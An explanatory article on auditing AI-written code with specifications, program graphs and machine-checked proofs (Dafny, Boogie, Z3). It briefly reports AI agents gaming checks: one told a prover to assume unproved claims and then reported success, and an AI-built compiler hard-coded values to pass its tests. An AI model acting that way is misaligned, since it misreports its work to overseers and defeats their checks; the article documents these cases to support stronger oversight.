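# Verified intermediate representations and formal checks for auditing AI-written code

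## What has to be checked when an AI agent writes the code?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. For decades, this took too much work for most projects. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by a researcher who works on verified compilers. Language models can now write many of these proofs, but they also write ordinary code faster than people can read it. An AI agent (or coding agent) is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps, using tools such as a compiler. The question for auditing such agents' work is how far machine-checked proofs, together with structured forms of a program that are easier for a machine to work with than text, can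 replace a person who reads every line.

### The review bottleneck

Software teams have long caught mistakes by reading each other's work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it, comments, and approves it before it merges into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at one software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. Merged pull requests per engineer rose 2.31-fold, and by the end of the period about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI authorship.

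Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because a count of reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company also had many new code repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its gain in output is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

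By Anthropic's own count in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace with Claude, and it has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180% but releases by only 30%, which is consistent with human bottlenecks later in the development process.

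It is less clear whether people neglect AI-written code in particular. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests at 224 organisations and finds that humans reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain most of it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said that their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so its percentages deserve some caution.

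### A function that passes its tests

An auditor who opens a change from an agent wants to know three things. Does the code do what the user asked for? Does it do anything else? Will it stay safe on inputs that nobody tried? A very small program is enough to show that the answers can come apart. Suppose that a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and the agent delivers this Python:

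```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The agent adds three tests, and all three pass. The list 3, 1, 2 gives 3, the list 5 gives 5, and the list 2, 9, 4 gives 9. But on the list −4, −2, the function returns 0, which is not in the list. Starting `best` at 0 amounts to assuming that no list is entirely negative, and the tests rest on the same assumption. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) makes the general point that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and that when the AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence.

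Getting independent evidence requires comparing the code with something outside it. A specification is a precise statement of what code must do, written so that a machine can check the code against it. For a single function, it is usually a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition must hold before the function runs, which here means that the list contains at least one number. The postcondition must hold when the function finishes, which here means that the result is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it.

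This postcondition allows only one answer for a given list. If two numbers, a and b, both satisfied it, then a ≤ b, because a is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds b. By the same argument b ≤ a, so a and b are equal. Both clauses are necessary. The faulty function satisfies "nothing in the list exceeds the result" on every possible list, including lists of negative numbers, so a specification without "the result is in the list" would miss the bug.

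### What reading, testing and proof can settle

Of the three methods, only reading works when nobody has written down what the code should do. A reviewer who remembers the request can compare the code with it and also notice unexpected behavior, such as a line in `largest` that sends the list to a remote server. But reading depends on human attention, which can fail. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL cryptographic library that exposed the private communications of millions of users, went undetected through two years of code review, as de Moura recalls in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Reading is also a poor way to find out how code handles untried inputs, because the reader has to think of them first.

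Testing runs the program itself, including its compiler and libraries, so it can catch mistakes that reasoning about the source text cannot. But it covers only the inputs that a person or tool picks, and a list of just two 64-bit integers can take 2¹²⁸ different values, about 3 × 10³⁸. Some bugs are still easy to find. A tool that generates random test lists would find the fault in `largest` almost at once, since about one random pair in four is entirely negative. The same tool would almost certainly miss a bug that appeared only when the list contained one particular 64-bit number. De Moura points out that an attacker can study a test suite and plant such a bug. AI agents can also tailor code to its tests with no attacker involved. He cites a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents wrote in two weeks and that, by his account, contains hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite.

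A proof covers every input that the precondition allows, because the prover reasons about an arbitrary list instead of running the function on a particular one (a later section goes through the steps). No valid proof exists for the faulty `largest`, and the failed attempt often yields a counterexample such as −4, −2. A proof is by far the strongest evidence available to an auditor worried about untried inputs. Part of that evidence takes little effort to get, because certain failures, such as reading past the end of a list, are wrong in any program, and nobody has to explain what a function is for to rule them out.

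Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, shows how much formal proof can establish and what it can miss. AI agents under his supervision wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for formal analysis, though one component, a hash map, was human-written. The SPARK prover proved 49,280 obligations across the collection. For a few components, the proofs establish that the code computes the right function. For most, they establish only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access. One component with only run-time proofs, an encoder in an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest variant of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones. The encoder passed all its run-time safety proofs and the standard test vectors for the smallest variant, and only the vectors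 for the larger variants revealed the mistake. The proofs missed it because they covered only whether the code was safe on every input, not whether it did what the user asked for.

Proving that code does nothing extra depends most on what someone thought to specify. A version of `largest` that returns the right number and also copies the list into a file satisfies the contract above, because the contract mentions only the result. Ruling out the copy requires another clause, or a language that makes functions declare such effects. Timing leaks are a harder case of the same problem. If a cryptographic routine runs slightly longer on some secret keys than on others, someone who measures the running time can learn about the key. De Moura holds that a formal proof of constant-time behaviour would catch such a leak instantly. Philipp, whose proofs concerned what the code computes, found that they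 could not detect timing leaks and used measuring tools instead. The two positions are compatible, because a proof can exclude a leak only if someone has stated the property in a system that represents timing.

### Trees, graphs and the tools that check them

Programs that analyse other programs usually start from an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents a program as a tree of its grammatical parts, rather than from text. In the AST of `largest`, the conditional is a node whose children are the comparison of `x` with `best` and the assignment that runs if the comparison is true. The AST doesn't record spacing, so two files that differ only in layout give the same tree.

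An intermediate representation (IR) is any form of a program between what its author writes and what the machine runs, used for analysis or translation. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates the Rust compiler's own representation into an intermediate language called VIR, then into a simpler one called AIR that is built around statements and assertions, and finally into logical formulas. A typed program graph represents a program as nodes and edges, each labeled with the kind of data or effect it carries. In such a graph, the file-copying version of `largest` would contain a node with a label such as "writes to disk", which a tool could find without analyzing the rest of the function.

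Two families of tools then do the proving. An SMT solver, such as Z3, automatically decides whether many kinds of logical formula can be satisfied. A verifier uses it to search for a list on which the function breaks its contract. If the solver answers "satisfiable", it can supply such a list, and anyone can run the function on it to confirm the failure. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no such list exists and the function passes, but it comes with no example to test. The user has to trust the solver, and Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including Z3. His remedy is to make the solver emit a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much smaller program can check.

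Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are designed around a small program called the kernel, which checks every step of a proof written by a person or an AI. De Moura, who created both Z3 and Lean, says a suitable kernel is a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit in full. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels written in different programming languages. A disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that checking with only one could miss.

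The trusted base is everything that must be correct, but has not been proved correct, for a proof to hold for the running program. For a verifier like Verus, it usually includes the solver and the translation into formulas, while for a proof assistant it includes the kernel. For both, it normally also includes the compiler, the hardware, and the judgement that the specification matches what the user meant.

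### Treating the agent as an untrusted author

The central idea of the approach is that the AI agent is not part of that trusted base. This idea is older than language models. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system could safely run a program from a stranger. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the operating system publishes a safety policy, the stranger attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. The stranger's reputation doesn't matter, because an incorrect proof fails the check.

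An agent is a stranger in this sense, and some evidence supports the caution. While building another encryption component, one of the agents in Philipp's project could not complete some of the required proofs, so it told the prover to assume the unproved claims and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed the assumptions. An agent's report on its own work is therefore weak evidence, and the auditor should ask for evidence that a separate checker can confirm without assuming anything about the agent. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an ideal case in which the compiler is also proved correct and the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

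In the system that Philipp built, a person decides what the software is for and reviews each specification, but no person reviews the generated code or the proofs. This does not reduce the amount to review for `largest`, whose contract is about as long as the function, but it does when the code is long and its purpose is simple to state. De Moura describes an experiment in which Claude, with minimal human guidance, converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved its main property, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs under a gigabyte. The formal statement takes three lines and does not cover whether the compressed data is any smaller. Where the purpose is harder to state, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that its fast version gives the same results.

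Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who co-authored the study of the company whose output doubled, said in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." Specifying correctness is hardest for products such as social media services, which must cope with the unpredictable behaviour of millions of users. For a sorting routine, a file format or an encryption standard, a usable definition of correctness often exists before anyone writes the code.

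## What can a reviewer learn from a program's structure alone?

An auditor can answer many questions about a program without running it and without a specification, once a tool has turned the text into a form where the answers are easy to look up. The following Python function emails a customer the total of an order:

```python
def receipt(order, debug):
    body = "Total: " + str(order.total)
    if debug:
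        body = body + order.card
    send_email(order.address, body)
```

The function has a fault that a hurried reader could miss. When `debug` is true, it puts the customer's card number in the email.

### From text to tree to graphs

A parser turns the text into an abstract syntax tree. Without some of the detail, the tree looks like this:

```
function receipt(order, debug)
├─ assign body
│   └─ "Total: " + call str(order.total)
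├─ if debug
│   └─ assign body
│       └─ body + order.card
└─ call send_email(order.address, body)
```

A tool can list the functions that `receipt` calls, `str` and `send_email`, by walking the tree and collecting every call. (A text search for `send_email` would also find comments that mention the name.) Checking whether `receipt` reaches the network is slightly harder, because that depends on what `send_email` does. The tool has to look up that function, then the functions it calls, and so on. The result is a call graph, with a node for each function and an edge from each function to every function it calls. If a path leads from `receipt` to a function that opens a network connection, `receipt` may use the network.

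A control-flow graph shows the order in which a program's statements can run. Its nodes are statements, and an edge leads from A to B if B can run immediately after A. In `receipt`, the first assignment leads to the test of `debug`. From there, one edge leads to the second assignment, which leads to `send_email`, and another leads straight to `send_email`. A tool can use this graph to check whether one statement always runs before another. If company policy required a call to `redact` before every email, the tool would look for a path to `send_email` that does not call `redact`, and here it would find two.

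A data-flow graph shows where values go. An edge connects each place where a variable receives a value to each place that may use that value. The card number goes into `body` on the fourth line, and `body` goes into the email on the fifth, so a path leads from the card number to the network. Security engineers call the search for such paths taint analysis. They name the sensitive sources, such as `order.card`, and the dangerous destinations, such as `send_email`, and the tool reports every path from a source to a destination.

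### Type and effect labels

In a typed program graph, a type label such as "string" describes data, and an effect label such as "network" describes what a function can do besides return a value. Effects spread from a function to its callers. If `receipt` calls `send_email`, which has the label "network", then `receipt` gets that label too, and so does everything that calls `receipt`. Given labels for the basic library functions, a checker can work out all the others. It can also reject a function declared "pure", meaning free of effects, if that function calls `receipt`. An auditor checking what a change can do to the outside world can then skip the pure functions.

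Effect labels are too coarse to reveal the leak, since `receipt` is labelled "network" with or without it. Types can be more precise. If card numbers had their own type and `send_email` accepted only ordinary strings, the fourth line would be a type error, and the auditor could find it without the data-flow graph. Both effect labels and types are reliable only if those on the lowest-level functions are correct. If someone labels a logging function pure although it posts to a server, the mistake carries over to every function that calls it.

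### Comparing two versions

Reviewers mostly look at changes rather than whole programs, and the usual tools show a change as lines added and removed in each file. If an agent repairs `receipt` by deleting the `if` statement and also reformats the whole file, a line-by-line comparison may mark nearly everything as changed, while a comparison of the two syntax trees reports one deletion. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024) explains that tree comparison tools compute an edit script, a sequence of updates, additions, deletions and moves that turns one tree into the other. A move can matter as much as a deletion. If the agent moved `send_email` above the `if`, the tree would contain the same statements, but the card number would never leave the program.

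The same paper cites experiments in which tree comparison helped professional developers understand complex changes. It also finds that the edit scripts often fail to reflect the intent behind a change.

A reviewer can also group the functions in a change by its call graph. In *CG-Diff*, Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026) examined 7,490 pull requests from popular open-source Python projects and found that in about 40% of them, calls linked at least half of the changed functions to one another. They then read 15 well-connected pull requests closely and found 110 called functions that a reader had to see to understand the caller. Of these, 58 were in a different file from the caller. Only one person judged which functions were necessary.

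One code review tool displays each changed function together with the functions it calls. Seven developers each reviewed one pull request with it and one with GitHub's standard view. The call-graph view helped them orient themselves, and they searched and scrolled less. But functions that appeared in several groups disoriented them, and changes outside any function, such as imports, were harder to notice. Overlooking imports is a problem for an audit because an agent would use one to bring in an unfamiliar library.

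Better navigation may not help reviewers catch more faults, and there is little evidence either way. Gyawali and colleagues describe an earlier tool, ReviewVis, which drew classes and methods as a graph. Developers found it helpful for mid-sized changes, but the graph became harder to read as changes grew. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) describes a tool that compares execution traces as well as code. Its creators demonstrated it on a single Java project and reported no quantitative results. Of the experiments that *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists, the one closest to an auditor's concern tested whether an analysis of what a change affects helps reviewers find bugs. It had 11 participants and predates coding agents, whose changes may go wrong in different ways from human ones.

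### Counting unsafe blocks in Bun

A structural count can be useful even when a change is far too large to read with care. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to Rust. About 64 instances of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, and the resulting change added more than a million lines. Sumner read much of the code himself. For the rest he relied on other Claude instances that reviewed each change and on a test suite with more than a million assertions. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there.)

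Rust's compiler rules out certain memory errors, such as using memory after the program has freed it, except inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for avoiding them. Zig has no such keyword, so the port gave reviewers a new list of risky places to check. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), a page marked as AI-generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks on 21 May, before any release of the port. It estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them and that about 4,000 would have to stay. Anyone can repeat the count with a single text search, but the split between removable and permanent blocks rests on judgement and partly on estimates. In July, Sumner put the total at about 13,000, covering some 4% of the Rust code. Of these blocks, 78% were a single line, such as one call into a C library. An auditor worried about memory errors could reasonably start with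 that 4%.

Reviewers still need to check the rest of the code. Bun's audit recommends first fixing functions that Rust treats as safe but that are wrong, which leaves the count unchanged. The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and Sumner traces most of them to code that had the same syntax in both languages but behaved differently. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its arguments, whereas Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that registered a file for automatic reloading, so in release builds the call never ran and reloading broke for some projects. A tool that compared only the shape of the two syntax trees would have missed this bug.

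### An audit of 174 control programs

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, built a five-layer automated audit for AI-written code that combines structural checks with proof and testing. They had a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly every run) write short Python programs to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. Before each pass through the rollers, the program decides how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

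The first layer runs 29 checks on the abstract syntax tree (AST), in eight categories. They look for a wrong function signature, forbidden imports or file access, failure to consult the mask (the simulator's list of permitted actions), unbounded outputs, unguarded division, ignored inputs, missing return values and control logic that ignores the slab's thickness. The checks flagged one program for keeping a running state in a global variable.

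The second layer, interval analysis, aims to show that every output stays within its permitted range. It replaces each input with the range of values it can take and does the program's arithmetic on those ranges. For example, if the current thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and the target is between 5 and 15 mm, the current thickness minus the target is between −10 and 105 mm.

The third layer is a list of 11 formal requirements for a rolling mill. Three safety requirements forbid thinning the slab below its target, exceeding the limit for one pass, or specifying a negative reduction. Three concern direction. For instance, a thicker slab should get a larger reduction. Three more require only that each output respond to the relevant inputs, and the last two require deterministic and continuous behaviour.

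In the fourth layer, a translator turns the AST into constraints for the solver Z3. Each input becomes a symbolic variable, and each `if` statement becomes an expression whose value depends on the condition. Z3 then searches for permitted inputs that break a requirement (the next section explains this kind of proof). To check that changing one input moves the output in the required direction, the audit translates the program twice, makes all other inputs equal, and has Z3 search for a pair of cases where the output moves the wrong way. The translator cannot handle some constructs, such as array operations and calls to helper functions. The fifth layer checks requirements that depend on these constructs by running the program on 207 test inputs, 200 of them random.

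The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program and at most 0.24. It proved the three safety requirements for all 174 programs, largely because of the mask. Z3 proves that every reduction on the mask is safe, and the tests then check whether the program keeps to the mask. Among the other requirements, Z3 proved for 45 programs that higher force never leads to faster rolling, and found counterexamples for two. In the tests, 13 programs failed the requirement that thicker slabs get larger reductions. In 92 of the 174 programs, the rolling speed never responded to force or temperature. The AST checks found unguarded divisions in 45% of the programs.

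Running the audit on so many programs also exposed faults in the audit itself, which Siboni and colleagues corrected before reporting these results. Mistakes in the simulated masks had made 22 sound programs look faulty. A worse error was in the translator, which kept a variable's old value when it could not translate an assignment. Z3's proofs that thicker slabs get larger reductions were therefore invalid for 63 programs. One was the highest-scoring program, which gives a 2.0 mm reduction at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The corrected translator treats such a variable as unknown, and the requirement is checked by testing instead, but the 207 test inputs did not reveal this violation either.

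The highest-scoring program had another fault that no layer was designed to find. It stalled on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the slab reached 5.400015 mm on its way to 2 mm, and a tiny rounding margin made the program request a 0.5 mm reduction instead of finishing the job. The mill ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the same state repeated until time ran out. The program never broke a safety requirement, and none of the 11 requirements covered progress. Siboni and colleagues give a one-line requirement that would have caught the stall.

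### Making the graph the thing the agent edits

All of these tools start from text and recover the structure from it. Some projects would have the agent build the graph directly.

*Agint* (Chivukula, Somasundaram and Somasundaram, 2025) describes a system that turns a plain-language request into a graph of tasks. Each node starts as a description, then gains types, then a specification with preconditions and postconditions, and finally code. Users can run the graph before every node is finished, with a language model standing in for the missing parts. The system tracks effects on files, networks and databases so that it can undo them. Unfinished nodes are difficult to audit because a model may write their code only while the program runs, after any review of the graph. The paper illustrates Agint with examples and leaves evaluation on established benchmarks to future work.

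In osalabs' *AIRL*, a small open-source project, the program is a typed graph. An agent changes it by sending operations such as "add function" or "rename symbol", and a checker verifies types and effects. A reviewer can ask for the call graph or a summary of effects, or have the system print the program as Python or TypeScript. The graph is what runs, so a person who reads the Python has to trust that it matches the graph. The project lists more than 200 software tests but no study of reviewers.

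clauz3, an experimental tool, leaves the agent writing ordinary Python but changes what the user reads. The agent attaches a contract to its program, such as "emails only Bob" or "spends at most $5", and a prover checks the contract on every branch before anything runs. To do so, it turns each call to a trusted function into an effect fact, which records the function, its arguments and the condition under which the call happens. A design note, clauz3's *Effect IR*, proposes to make these facts an explicit intermediate representation with two forms. People would read and approve an audit form, written in simple logic, while a small checker would process a proof form in the solver's own notation, which is too cluttered with technical detail for anyone to give informed consent to. The note insists that the audit form must itself be executable, because a mere description by the agent would be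 one more unverified claim.

This separation is still only planned. According to clauz3's *Background And Related Work*, the tool has no adversarial benchmark yet, and its proofs depend on accurate descriptions of the trusted functions. It also cannot yet track where a value came from, so it could not express a rule that card numbers must never reach an email. Meijer's Guardians, a related system, can express such rules. Its agent writes the whole plan before seeing any data, and a checker rejects the plan if the contents of a fetched email could flow into a message to an unapproved address.

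None of these projects reports testing whether people audit better with its graph than with ordinary code. The case for the graphs is based on design arguments, and the small studies of call-graph views are the closest thing to evidence.

### Why structural checks must approximate

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an unsafe block, which a tool can decide. Whether a program ever emails a card number is a question about its behaviour, and a similar argument shows that no tool can answer it correctly for every program.

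No tool can always tell whether a program will ever send an email. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P that sends no email finishes. We would add a final line to P that sends an email, and the new program would send one exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

A tool can be right about many programs, but on arbitrary code it must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. Most tools that aim to miss nothing assume that more can happen than actually does, which produces false alarms. If every caller of `receipt` passes `debug` as false, the card number never leaks, but an analysis of `receipt` alone will report a leak because it assumes that both branches can run. Interval analysis has the same weakness. The range from −10 to 105 mm includes slabs thinner than their target, which a safe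 program never produces. For 55% of the programs in the steel-mill audit, interval analysis could not confirm that the thickness reduction stayed in range, although the full audit found no safety error in any of them.

A tool that follows only the calls it can identify in the code misses others. A Python program can assemble a function's name while it runs, for example by joining "send_" to "email", and a tool that collects calls by name will not find that call. The tool could assume that any such call might reach any function, but then it would also flag harmless programs. Misses are more worrying when the author is an untrusted agent, because the agent may have written the code in exactly the way the tool cannot follow.

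A tool can also reject code it cannot analyse. For example, clauz3 supports only a subset of Python and aims to reject everything else. Human programmers tend to resent such limits, but an agent can rewrite a rejected function with little effort, so a strict subset may be easier to impose on agents than on people.

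## How does a machine prove that code meets its contract?

A verifier turns code and its contract into logical formulas and then tries to prove them. The method goes back to the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to reason about a program by attaching logical statements to points in it. In Hoare's notation, which is still standard, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true when the code C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, {x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10} is a true triple, where := means assignment. For a whole function, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition.

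### Working backwards from the postcondition

The condition x ≤ 3 would also guarantee x ≤ 10 in that example, but it excludes other starting values that work. The least demanding condition that guarantees Q is called the weakest precondition, wp(C, Q). It holds for exactly the starting states from which C runs without error and, if it finishes, makes Q true. The triple {P} C {Q} therefore holds exactly when P implies wp(C, Q), which is a question of pure logic.

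Leino (2016), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, gives a rule for calculating wp for each kind of statement. Three rules cover most code without loops (⇒ means "implies", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

```
wp(x := E, Q)              =  Q with E in place of x
wp(S; T, Q)                =  wp(S, wp(T, Q))
wp(if B then S else T, Q)  =  (B ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(T, Q))
```

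The assignment rule for x := E works because whatever must be true of x afterwards must be true of E beforehand. The sequence rule handles the last statement first. Suppose the code is x := x + 1 followed by x := 2 · x, and the goal is x ≤ 10. Before the doubling, 2 · x ≤ 10 must hold, so x ≤ 5. Before the addition, x + 1 ≤ 5 must hold, so x must be at most 4 when the code starts.

The branch rule applies to the core of the list-maximum function, which sets best := x if x > best and otherwise does nothing. The goal is x ≤ best. If the test succeeds, the assignment rule turns the goal into x ≤ x, which is always true. If the test fails, x ≤ best is already true. The weakest precondition is therefore "true", so this code reaches its goal from any starting state.

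A loop is harder because the tool cannot know in advance how many passes it will make. The author therefore supplies a loop invariant J, and the rule for "while B do S" requires three things:

```
J
for all values of the variables that S changes:  J ∧ B   ⇒  wp(S, J)
for all values of the variables that S changes:  J ∧ ¬B  ⇒  Q
```

The loop invariant J must be true when the loop starts, and any pass that begins with J true must end with J true. By induction, J is then true after any number of passes. When the loop's test fails, J must also imply the postcondition Q. Choosing J is the hard part. According to Purdue University's *Loop Invariants and Introduction to Dafny* (2025), an invariant must be weak enough to follow from the precondition and strong enough to imply the postcondition.

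### The list maximum in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in auto-active verifier, which means that the author annotates the code and the tool looks for the proof. Here is a correct version of `largest` with its contract:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= best
{
  best := xs[0];
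  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] <= best
  {
    if xs[i] > best {
      best := xs[i];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The length of the list is `|xs|`, and its elements run from `xs[0]` to `xs[|xs| - 1]`. The `requires` line is the earlier precondition for `largest`, and the two `ensures` lines are the earlier postcondition. The three `invariant` lines form J. They describe the loop partway through, when `best` is the largest of the first `i` elements.

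The loop rule gives three verification conditions. The entry condition comes from substituting the starting values, 1 for `i` and `xs[0]` for `best`, into J:

```
|xs| > 0  ⇒  1 ≤ 1 ≤ |xs|  ∧  xs[0] in xs
             ∧  (for all k with 0 ≤ k < 1:  xs[k] ≤ xs[0])
```

A list with at least one element has a length of at least 1 and contains its first element. The only k to consider is 0, and `xs[0]` does not exceed itself.

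The preservation condition is that J and `i < |xs|` together imply `wp(body, J)`. Working backwards, the tool first replaces `i` with `i + 1`, so the goal becomes that `best` is in the list and that nothing in the first `i + 1` elements exceeds it. The `if` statement then gives two cases. If `xs[i] > best`, the new `best` is `xs[i]`, which is in the list. By J, every earlier element was at most the old `best`, so it is less than `xs[i]`. If `xs[i] ≤ best`, `best` stays the same and is at least as large as `xs[i]` and every earlier element. In both cases `i + 1` is at most `|xs|`, because `i` was less than `|xs|`.

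The exit condition is:

```
J  ∧  i ≥ |xs|  ⇒  best in xs
                   ∧  (for all k with 0 ≤ k < |xs|:  xs[k] ≤ best)
```

J says that `i` is at most `|xs|`, so `i` equals `|xs|`, and the invariant about the first `i` elements becomes a statement about the whole list. On the list 5, 3, 7, the loop makes two passes:

| Moment | `i` | `best` | Elements that J covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 5 | 5 |
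| After one pass | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 |
| After two passes | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 |

The run only illustrates the argument, since the proof never mentions 5, 3 or 7.

Dafny also proves that `xs[0]` and `xs[i]` never reach outside the list and that the loop ends, although the contract includes neither requirement. To prove that the loop ends, Dafny needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot go below zero. Here it infers `|xs| - i` automatically.

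### Breaking the code

Which condition fails depends on the mistake. Starting `best` and `i` at 0 and letting the first invariant allow `i` to be 0 reproduces the earlier Python bug. The entry condition then requires that 0 be in the list, which does not follow from the list being non-empty. A single-element list containing −4 is a counterexample.

If the start is correct but the comparison is reversed, so that the code tests `xs[i] < best`, the preservation condition fails. On 5, 3, 7, the first pass changes `best` from 5 to 3, which is less than the earlier element 5. If the comparison is correct but the loop runs only while `i < |xs| - 1`, the entry and preservation conditions still hold, but the exit condition fails because the loop can stop before it reaches the last element. On 5, 3, 7, it returns 5.

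Deleting `i := i + 1` leaves all three conditions true, because a pass that doesn't change `i` preserves J. But on any list with two or more elements, the loop runs forever. A Hoare triple requires Q to hold only if the code finishes, so an author could satisfy any contract with a loop that never ends. Dafny rejects this version because `|xs| - i` no longer shrinks.

A check can also fail when the code is right. Without the line `invariant best in xs`, the program still returns the maximum, but Dafny cannot prove the exit condition. After the loop, it can use only the remaining invariants and the failed test, and these allow a state that no run reaches, in which the list is 5, 3, 7, `i` is 3 and `best` is 8. So a failed check can mean that the code is wrong or that an annotation is wrong or missing. *Getting Started with Dafny*, by Koenig and Leino, adds that the prover may not be powerful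 enough, and concedes that it can be difficult to tell which of these is the cause.

The auditor's task is easier than the author's because the auditor does not need to read the invariants. A false invariant makes the entry or preservation condition fail, so it cannot lead to a false proof. But code can satisfy a wrong contract, so a person needs to judge the contract, which is the first four of the 18 lines above.

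The same division keeps larger programs manageable. Koenig and Leino explain that when Dafny checks one method, it uses only the contracts of the other methods, not their bodies. When a method calls `Largest`, Dafny must prove that the list passed to it is non-empty, and may then assume only the two `ensures` lines. If an agent later rewrites the body of `Largest` and the new body passes, every caller's proof remains valid.

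### From Dafny to Boogie to Z3

Dafny does not apply the loop rule itself. It translates the program into Boogie, which Microsoft's *Boogie* (2008) describes as an intermediate language on which to build verifiers for other languages. Boogie plays the part that an intermediate representation plays in a compiler, and verifiers for C and for Spec#, a version of C#, have used it as well. Three of its statements exist mainly for proofs. `assert E` means that E must be true at this point. `assume E` tells the verifier to ignore every run in which E is false. `havoc x` gives x an arbitrary value. Their rules are short:

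```
wp(assert E, Q)  =  E ∧ Q
wp(assume E, Q)  =  E ⇒ Q
wp(havoc x, Q)   =  for all x: Q
```

With these statements, a translator can replace a loop by code that has no loop. In simplified form, `Largest` becomes:

```
assume |xs| > 0;
best := xs[0];  i := 1;
assert J;
havoc best, i;
assume J;
if (i < |xs|) {
    if (xs[i] > best) { best := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
    assert J;
    assume false;
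}
assert Q;
```

The first `assert J` produces the entry condition. The `havoc` and the `assume J` after it then put the program at the start of an arbitrary pass, where only J is known. If the loop's test succeeds, the program runs one pass and asserts J again, which produces the preservation condition. The `assume false` then discards that path, since it has nothing left to check. If the test fails, the program goes to `assert Q`, which produces the exit condition.

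Boogie calculates the weakest precondition of this code and passes the resulting formulas to an SMT solver, usually Z3. For the exit condition, Z3 searches for a list and values of `best` and `i` that make J true, `i < |xs|` false and Q false. If Z3 proves that none exist, the condition holds. Z3 can also stop without an answer, because no procedure can decide every formula that contains "for all". Dafny then reports an error even though the condition may be true.

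Leino's example of a method that reverses a linked list in place shows how this works on harder code. The verifier checked it in about a second on a desktop computer of the time, but the author had to do much more work. The loop itself needs four ordinary assignments, while the proof needs a dozen lines of invariants, plus extra variables that are used only in the proof and must be updated on every pass.

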